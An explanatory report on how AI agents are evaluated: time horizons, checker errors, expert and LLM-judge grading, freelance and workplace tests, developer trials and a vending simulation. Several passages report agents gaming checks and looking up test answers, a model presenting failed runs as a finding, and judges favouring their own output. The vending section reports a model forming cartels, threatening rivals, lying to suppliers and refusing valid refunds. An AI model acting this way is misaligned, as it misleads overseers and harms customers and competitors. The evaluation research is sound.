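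1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance of succeeding in all of them is

p^k

| Success rate per run | At least one success in 8 runs | Success in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

The middle column matters to a company that can recognise a working repair, because it can start eight runs and keep one that passes its tests. The last column matters to a company whose agent corrects invoices every night without anyone checking them. An agent with a 70% success rate scores close to 100% in the middle column and very low in the last.

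Evaluators have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs on a task succeed, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in six runs and k = 3, this gives 4/20, or 20%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 30%, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful run to count more than once.

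Averaging over tasks also hides how consistent an agent is. METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about two thirds of the tasks. If METR ran each task its usual six times, an agent with a 50% chance on every task would have succeeded every time on 1.6% of them and at least once on 98.4%. GPT-5 was therefore much more dependable on the tasks it could do than its average suggests, and extra attempts helped it much less.

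### How METR calculates a time horizon

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one test can't be compared with 60% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

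METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own trials.

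METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the agent's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The curve has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. In effect, the agent plays against tasks instead of other models, and the logarithm of human time is each task's strength.

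If an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts the following:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. At that length, β times the number of doublings below H equals the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. That gives 2.3 doublings, or a horizon of about 24 minutes. The 99% horizon would be only 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

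### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says that an eight-hour time horizon does not imply that AI can automate jobs.

One reason is that the people METR times are new to the project. An engineer who knows the billing code might fix the double charge in an hour, while a freelancer seeing it for the first time needs four. The time to look up on the curve is the freelancer's four hours, so the agent in the example has a 35% chance of success.

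The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. Issuing 1,000 routine refunds is likewise a short task repeated, but repairing a system in which each fix reveals another problem is a long task in METR's sense.

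METR's tasks are mostly about software, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different software for running them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports how this changed the estimates, in minutes:

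| Model | Earlier 50% horizon (confidence interval) | New 50% horizon (confidence interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The models hadn't changed, so these differences come mainly from the tasks and from chance. Because the estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. It considers the new set better, but the result shows that a horizon depends on who chose the tasks and how.

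The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. These tasks matter most for long-horizon work, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

### When the tasks run out

By early 2026, the best models were reaching the top of this scale. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would be around 24 hours at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March this seemed much too low. Cotra still didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there were few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for them were guesses.

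On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder, METR called this "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

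Five tasks are too few, as a rough calculation shows. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each, its measured success rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With the slope in the earlier example, success changes by about 15 points per doubling of task length near the horizon, so a 22-point error shifts the estimated horizon by a factor of 2.8. Results on shorter tasks also help to fit the curve, but if the agent completes nearly all of them, they provide little evidence of where its success rate would fall to half.

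In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone couldn't settle this, so METR also relied on information from Anthropic.

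In a post from 20 November, METR says that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for this update, but most of the human times in the new set are still estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

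Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". People had to grade the designs because no program could check them.

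### How far the human times can be wrong

If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the order of the models and the doubling time would stay the same. Even a large error of this kind therefore wouldn't change which of two models ranks higher, though it could mislead someone who needs to know whether an agent can handle a two-day repair.

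*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured how much such errors matter. METR's method treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

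One possible bias has not been tested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter, relative to the easy ones, than they really are, which could also affect the doubling time.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

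The fit becomes less stable as models complete most of the tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake in its statistical model lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Time horizons are good evidence that agents' ability on checkable software tasks has grown very quickly, but much weaker evidence of a small difference between two current models.

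### When the check is wrong

A checker can reject good work or accept bad work. Let s be an agent's true success rate, f the share of good repairs that the checker rejects and g the share of bad ones that it accepts. The measured success rate is

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

If f and g are the same for two agents, A and B, the measured gap between them is

(1 − f − g)(s_A − s_B)

With f at 5% and g at 10%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The factor 1 − f − g corresponds to the detection probability in the voting model, where people caught roughly half of the planted factual errors. A reasonably careful checker should do better than that, and people can fix its mistakes once they find them.

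Mistakes are common even in carefully made task sets. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the set in total. METR says the usual reasons were confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program, or tasks that were easy to pass by cheating.

Cheating distorts rankings more than random error does because some agents cheat more than others. An agent might write billing code that recognises the test customers and charges only them correctly, or change the program that measures its success. Suppose agent A repairs 60% of faults and never cheats, while agent B repairs 50% and passes the tests by cheating on 30% of the rest. B's measured success rate is 65%, so it ranks above A. Convincing wrong answers reverse a ranking by votes in the same way, but they deceive a person instead of a program.

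A model can also pass a test without the intended ability if it has seen leaked solutions. Such leaks led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs open models only through providers that don't retain the data. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the checks.

### What records of the runs reveal

A pass or fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), a project to standardise agent evaluation, therefore examined the runs themselves. It describes 21,730 runs by nine models on nine tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. All the runs used one standard harness and cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

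The records contained 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run. That was too much for any team to read, even if a large part was earlier material resent to the model at each step, so Kapoor and Stroebl used language models to search for unusual behaviour. Some agents had looked for the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

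A checker that only looks for the right answer would accept one the agent had copied from the internet. A checker that only looks for a reservation in the airline's database would accept a flight booked with the wrong card. Designers can add a check for the card once they know about the problem, but they often discover such problems by reading the records. The study's published abstract doesn't give the frequency of these behaviours, so they are better evidence of what checkers can miss than of how much scores are inflated.

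### The harness in a task test

METR checked how much the harness affects its scores when it moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both differences were within the wide confidence intervals.

In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. On the enlarged task set, three models had almost identical time horizons in the two systems. METR's results therefore suggest that the harness has a modest effect on success, although Arena's HarnessTax study found that it can change costs considerably.

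METR chooses a harness to suit each model, so its scores come closer to what a model can do when it is set up well. But the scores also depend partly on how much effort went into the setup.

### Code that passes but shouldn't go live

A correct repair may still not be good enough for a software team to accept, or "merge". An agent's billing repair might pass all four hidden tests but copy the same 200 lines into three files, ignore the company's rules for logging payments and leave no explanation for the next engineer. A maintainer, the person responsible for the code, would send it back.

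METR scored agents' work both with automatic tests and as a whole, and performance was substantially lower when the work was judged as a whole. The success rates behind METR's time horizons come from automatic tests, so they overstate how often an agent delivers work that a team could use without changes.

Counting only the repairs that maintainers accept can change the order of models as well as their scores. If agent A passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those repairs, it delivers mergeable work on 30% of tasks. If agent B passes on 50% and maintainers accept 70% of its passing repairs, it delivers mergeable work on 35%. A company that plans to keep the code for years should prefer B, even though A has the higher test score.

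Automated checks can catch some of the problems maintainers object to, such as duplicated code or documentation the agent didn't update. It's harder to check automatically whether the explanation makes sense or whether the repair fits the company's plans for the billing system. A maintainer could also reject sound work for reasons of taste, so a repair that isn't merged may still be correct.

### Checked tasks compared with votes

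When work has a definite result, a good checker needs far fewer attempts than voters do to find the better agent. Suppose one agent repairs 60% of billing faults and another repairs 50%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 515 runs of each agent on separate tasks, or fewer if both agents attempt the same tasks. Under the simple voting model, voters who notice every failure would give the better agent 55% of the votes, and Lee's rule then requires about 1,050 decisive votes. If voters notice only half the failures, it requires about 4,200. Each vote requires one run from each agent.

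Votes still have the advantage of covering a wider range of tasks. Arena's users bring whatever they need done, including research, planning and documents, while METR's tasks are mostly software problems with complete instructions. Arena's users can also change a request halfway through or clarify it. Most checked tests leave this out, so their scores don't reflect whether an agent asks useful questions or is tiresome to work with.

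The selection of tasks may also favour current models. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Test designers also need answers that a program can check, so the tasks that are easiest to test are often the ones models have practised most. A high score on these tasks may not carry over to work without a checkable answer.

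OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Faisal also reports a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam put the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and estimated that extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher. The two sets of figures may use different tasks and definitions of success, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree on how to interpret the gap. For the billing company, the tests are much better evidence of whether an agent can make the repair than of whether it can decide which customers deserve compensation, or write to them in a way that keeps their business.

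## Expert grading and measured results of real work

Once the billing repair works, the company has to write to the customers it overcharged. A program can't check whether a letter is honest, tactful and likely to keep a customer. The company could show an experienced account manager letters from two agents and ask which is better, or whether each is good enough to send. It could also send the two versions to different customers and compare how many stay in each group.

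Researchers have tried evaluating AI agents by expert comparison, by a standard of acceptance, and by measured results. These methods can give different answers, since the better of two letters may still be unfit to send, and a letter that the manager approves may still lose customers.

### Experts compare finished work in GDPval

The best-known expert comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

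Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which an account manager at a medical-equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and follow certain World Health Organization standards. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

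The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. A grader reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled products, usually including the professional's. This is still a preference vote, but an expert casts it on finished work after more than an hour of reading, while the extra viewers in BrowserArena took 57 seconds.

Model identities were hidden less well than on Arena. Grok's responses sometimes included its name, and Claude's were often in the first person, so some graders may have guessed which model they were reading.

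Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study. Graders preferred its work to the professional's, or called a tie, in 47.6% of comparisons. With a sample of 220 tasks, the margin of error on that figure is up to 7 points, so the result is compatible with parity. Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

### What the experts rewarded

Experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work overall, partly for its appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, even though they spent an hour on each comparison. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. It led on plain text, while Claude led on every other type of file.

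Stray black squares spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDF files, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors, faults that would lead a client to send the work back. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them before finishing, the squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The same instructions also asked for correct and concise work, so layout may not explain the whole gain.

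The other models lost to professionals mostly because they didn't follow the instructions fully. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files or didn't use the reference data. Graders have to open the files, so they can't overlook a missing one.

Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. To see what this implies, suppose that one product in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. The experts then agree with probability

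q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts agree on 71% of pairs, each would pick the better output 82% of the time, and a majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time. This calculation ignores ties, treats all pairs as equally hard, and assumes that experts' mistakes are unrelated. A shared preference for attractive slides, for example, would raise their agreement without making them right more often.

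GDPval leaves out part of what makes long work difficult. Each request contains everything the agent needs, and the agent can't ask questions. In a separate experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing hints such as where to find a figure, and GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions. OpenAI's models also won less often on tasks that take people longer.

### LLM judges instead of experts

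Expert grading takes a lot of time. OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, which comes to 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In the model above, that five-point gap means the automated grader picks the better product 75% of the time and an expert 82%. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

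Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, replaces the experts with LLM judges. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the 220 public tasks and gives every model a command line and a web browser in the same harness. The judges compare two models' work without seeing the models' names, and the firm turns the results into ratings like Arena's.

The first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, made by one of the competitors. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the firm replaced it in June 2026 with a rotating panel of three leading models, partly to limit the influence of any one judge's quirks.

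One such quirk is that LLM judges favor their own responses. Arena found in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, for example, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%.

Using a panel of judges reduces this bias. Suppose a judge prefers its own maker's model in 60% of comparisons with an equally good rival. If it were the only judge, that model would gain a false lead of 70 rating points. If it decided a third of the comparisons and the other judges were neutral, the false lead would shrink to 23 points. That is still larger than many gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, and models whose makers have no judge on the panel get no such advantage.

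Researchers disagree about how much of this preference is unfair, since a strong model may choose its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models' preference for themselves is mostly deserved, but does harm on the questions they get wrong. Even this harm may not come from favoring their own work, because a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this, only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

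LLM judges still show some bias toward their own answers under stricter tests. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured this bias on pairs of answers of equal quality, so better quality couldn't explain a judge's preference for its own answer. Having the judges score answers in a structured way reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

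A biased judge can still produce a good ranking. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) compared rankings from pairwise comparisons with rankings by accuracy on problems with known answers, and found strong agreement. This is the best evidence in this area that comparisons by people or LLM judges track ability, because better models tend to be better at many things at once. It applies most safely to models that are far apart in ability. It is weaker evidence for work such as a letter or a market report, which has no answer key.

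### When is the work good enough?

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI showed other experts the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They rated 29% of it as unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. They thought another 23% was better than the professional's work, and most of the rest was acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so less than a fifth of all its work both lost and was unfit for use.

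A win doesn't guarantee usable work either. A standard of acceptance addresses this by fixing the bar in advance, whichever other models take part.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had commissioned on the platform Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music and web design. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours per project on average, and clients paid about $600. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

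The first results, from October 2025, were very low. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported 2.5% for the best agent, Manus, and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By July 2026, the best rate had risen to 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports:

| Model | Projects at the professional standard, out of 240 | Automation rate | Rate according to an LLM judge |
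|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 17.9% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is too large to be chance. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is five projects, which could easily be chance.

Better models account for only part of the rise in acceptance rates since 2025, because the agents' setup also changed. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. An acceptance rate therefore measures the model and its setup together, as does a vote on a run.

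An absolute standard can give wrong results when a program applies it, as with the LLM judge in the last column. The Center for AI Safety built the judge as an agent that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and tuned it until its acceptance rate on older models matched people's. On the newer models, it accepted two to three times as much work as people did, but it still put the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90).

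In one project, the client wanted a dimensioned floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model it should have been rendered from was a crude, misshapen block. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which current agents are still weak at operating.

The same problem affects any claim that GDPval-AA compares models with people. In June, Artificial Analysis set professionals' work at roughly 1,000 points. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. If the two versions share a scale, the judges would prefer that model's work to a professional's about 97% of the time. Experience with the Remote Labor Index, whose tasks are different and longer, suggests that such judges can be trusted much more to rank models than to measure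 how far they are from human work.

On the index, unlike on GDPval, models succeed no less often on projects that took people longer. They complete some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so they suit this work poorly.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

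Freelance projects come with a brief and clear limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on something closer to employment, the work of its own staff. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

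Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 65% in the October 2026 round, which covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task with such a score has still failed, because a manager would reject the work or ask for changes. If a task had 20 requirements and an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them about once in 5,500 attempts.

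The requirements also differ in importance. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who knows how such experiments go wrong would discard the resulting report, though someone reading only the report could find it interesting and well argued.

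*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in the November round met Epoch's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so self-preference isn't confined to chat answers.

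A 17-point gap between models that benchmarks rate as equal is a strong warning against choosing an agent by its benchmark average. It is less certain evidence of which model is better, because it comes from only 11 tasks at one employer. If the difference between the models varied by 20 points from task to task, the average would have a margin of error of about 13 points, only slightly smaller than the gap.

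A different model led on another set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. They argue that GDPval was wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because companies will pay for the most expensive models only in certain fields. A billing company doesn't need either benchmark's average if it can test the models on its own letters and repairs.

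The choice of tasks also helps explain why no model met the standard on any of them. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once agents can do them, a result of zero shows only that the remaining tasks are still too hard.

### Time saved, and time people think they saved

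Acceptable work can still waste time, because somebody has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task alone if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R the review time, H the time the professional needs for the task, and w the share of the model's work that is good enough.

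For the public tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes to do the work (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than a person, and its share of wins and ties (w) was 39%. Trying GPT-5 first, reviewing its output and redoing the work when it fell short took about 360 minutes in total, only 1.12 times faster than working without it. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the professional would have lost time. Trying the model saves time only if w exceeds about 28%. At 74%, the share GPT-5.2 Pro later reached, the total would fall to about 220 minutes, half of it spent on review.

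This is a calculation, and it assumes the professional recognises bad work during the review. In 2025, METR measured the time directly in a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

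Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The trial's participants knew their projects very well and were present for all of the work, yet they were wrong about whether the tool had helped. A user who hands a job to an agent and returns an hour later has less information to judge by. The trial is therefore strong evidence against using satisfaction to measure time saved.

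METR's result is weaker evidence against rankings by vote, because its developers compared working with AI to working without it, while voters compare one agent with another. As with missed errors, overestimates distort the ranking only if people overestimate some agents more than others. They might, for instance, overrate an agent that spares them typing but leaves them more to review. The trial could not test this.

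The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason, presumably the ones where AI helps most. Others ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were weak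 evidence of how much, and it set out to redesign the experiment.

Current agents work alone for much longer than Cursor did in early 2025, so people now spend more time writing instructions and reviewing results. Neither trial shows how well people judge how long this takes. The follow-up removes the reason to think AI slows experienced developers down, but it doesn't show that they have become better at estimating its effect.

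### Earning as much with worse conduct

Money earned seems a more objective measure than opinion, and a simulated business can provide it without months of waiting. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, has them run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In this long-horizon task, the agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with late deliveries and complaints. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes runs of many millions of tokens, with each model's score averaged over five runs.

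In July 2026, Andon Labs also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete with each other in six runs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first, as Stratta (2026) recounts in *Your AI Will Cheat on Its Own Test*. Their conduct was very different:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests approved | about 10% | about 71% |
| Refunds paid over six runs | $8.54 | $655 |
| Price truces broken | 11 | 2 |

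Opus 5 also formed price cartels in all six runs, though it had noted early on that price-fixing was illegal. It threatened rivals that wouldn't join and lied to suppliers about competing offers. Andon Labs estimated that refusing customers refunds earned it at most a few hundred dollars, compared with results of around $11,000.

A real vending business would not consider the two agents equally good, even if their balances suggested it, because cheated customers complain, leave or sue, and the balance at the end of the simulated year includes none of those later costs. The billing company could also be misled if it judged an agent by money kept, because an agent that quietly rejects valid refund claims would look better than one that pays them.

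Good conduct can also come with poor results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but performed worse. Stratta adds that scammers cheated Opus 4.8 thirty times more often than they cheated Opus 5. Because financial results and conduct don't predict each other, a company needs to measure both.

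The tie is only approximate because there were only six runs and each competing agent's income depends on what its rivals do. The instructions in such a simulation also reward only profit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the result doesn't prove that Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. The refusals are still on record, and ranking the agents by balance would not have revealed them.

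### Cost, delay and attribution

The studies differ greatly in what they cost and how precisely they measure:

| Study | Sample | Main human effort | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 tasks per model | about 2,000 hours of expert grading per model | up to 7 points on the win rate |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects per model | evaluators inspect every project | 5 points for Claude Fable 5 |
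| Epoch AI, October | 11 tasks per model | staff grade by hand | about 13 points on a gap, if gaps vary as assumed above |
| METR's 2025 trial | 246 tasks in total | about 500 hours of developers' work | 17 to 20 points on the change in time |
| Andon Labs' competition | 6 runs | almost none | not known |

Comparisons and acceptance tests are quick with enough graders. Fifty people working full time could grade a model on GDPval in about a week. A trial takes months, because people have to do the work at their normal pace. METR's second experiment ran for half a year, and developers changed their tools throughout.

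Trials also need far more tasks to detect a difference between two agents than between AI and no AI. METR's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 8% with 246 tasks. If developers' times varied as much in a trial of two agents, the trial would need about 1,450 tasks, or 2,900 hours of work, to have a 90% chance of detecting a 10% difference between the agents. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in 2025, the work would cost roughly $435,000, and both agents might be obsolete before the trial ended.

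The closer a measure gets to business results, the harder it is to tell how much the model contributed. In GDPval, every model attempts the same tasks, so a difference in win rate comes from the models or from how OpenAI ran them. OpenAI ran Claude in Claude's web interface, while its own models had web search and a tool for running code. METR's trial isolates the effect of allowing AI, but that effect combines the model, the editor and each developer's skill at using them. If a company's profits rise after it adopts an agent, it can't tell without random assignment how much of the increase came from the agent rather than from new prices or a good season.

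Randomly assigning the overcharged customers to receive one agent's letter or the other's would be easy but might not help. If 90% of customers stay after one letter and 92% after the other, detecting that difference with 90% probability takes about 4,300 customers per letter, and several months to see who leaves. A company that overcharged 300 people will learn more by having an account manager read the letters and decide which are fit to send.
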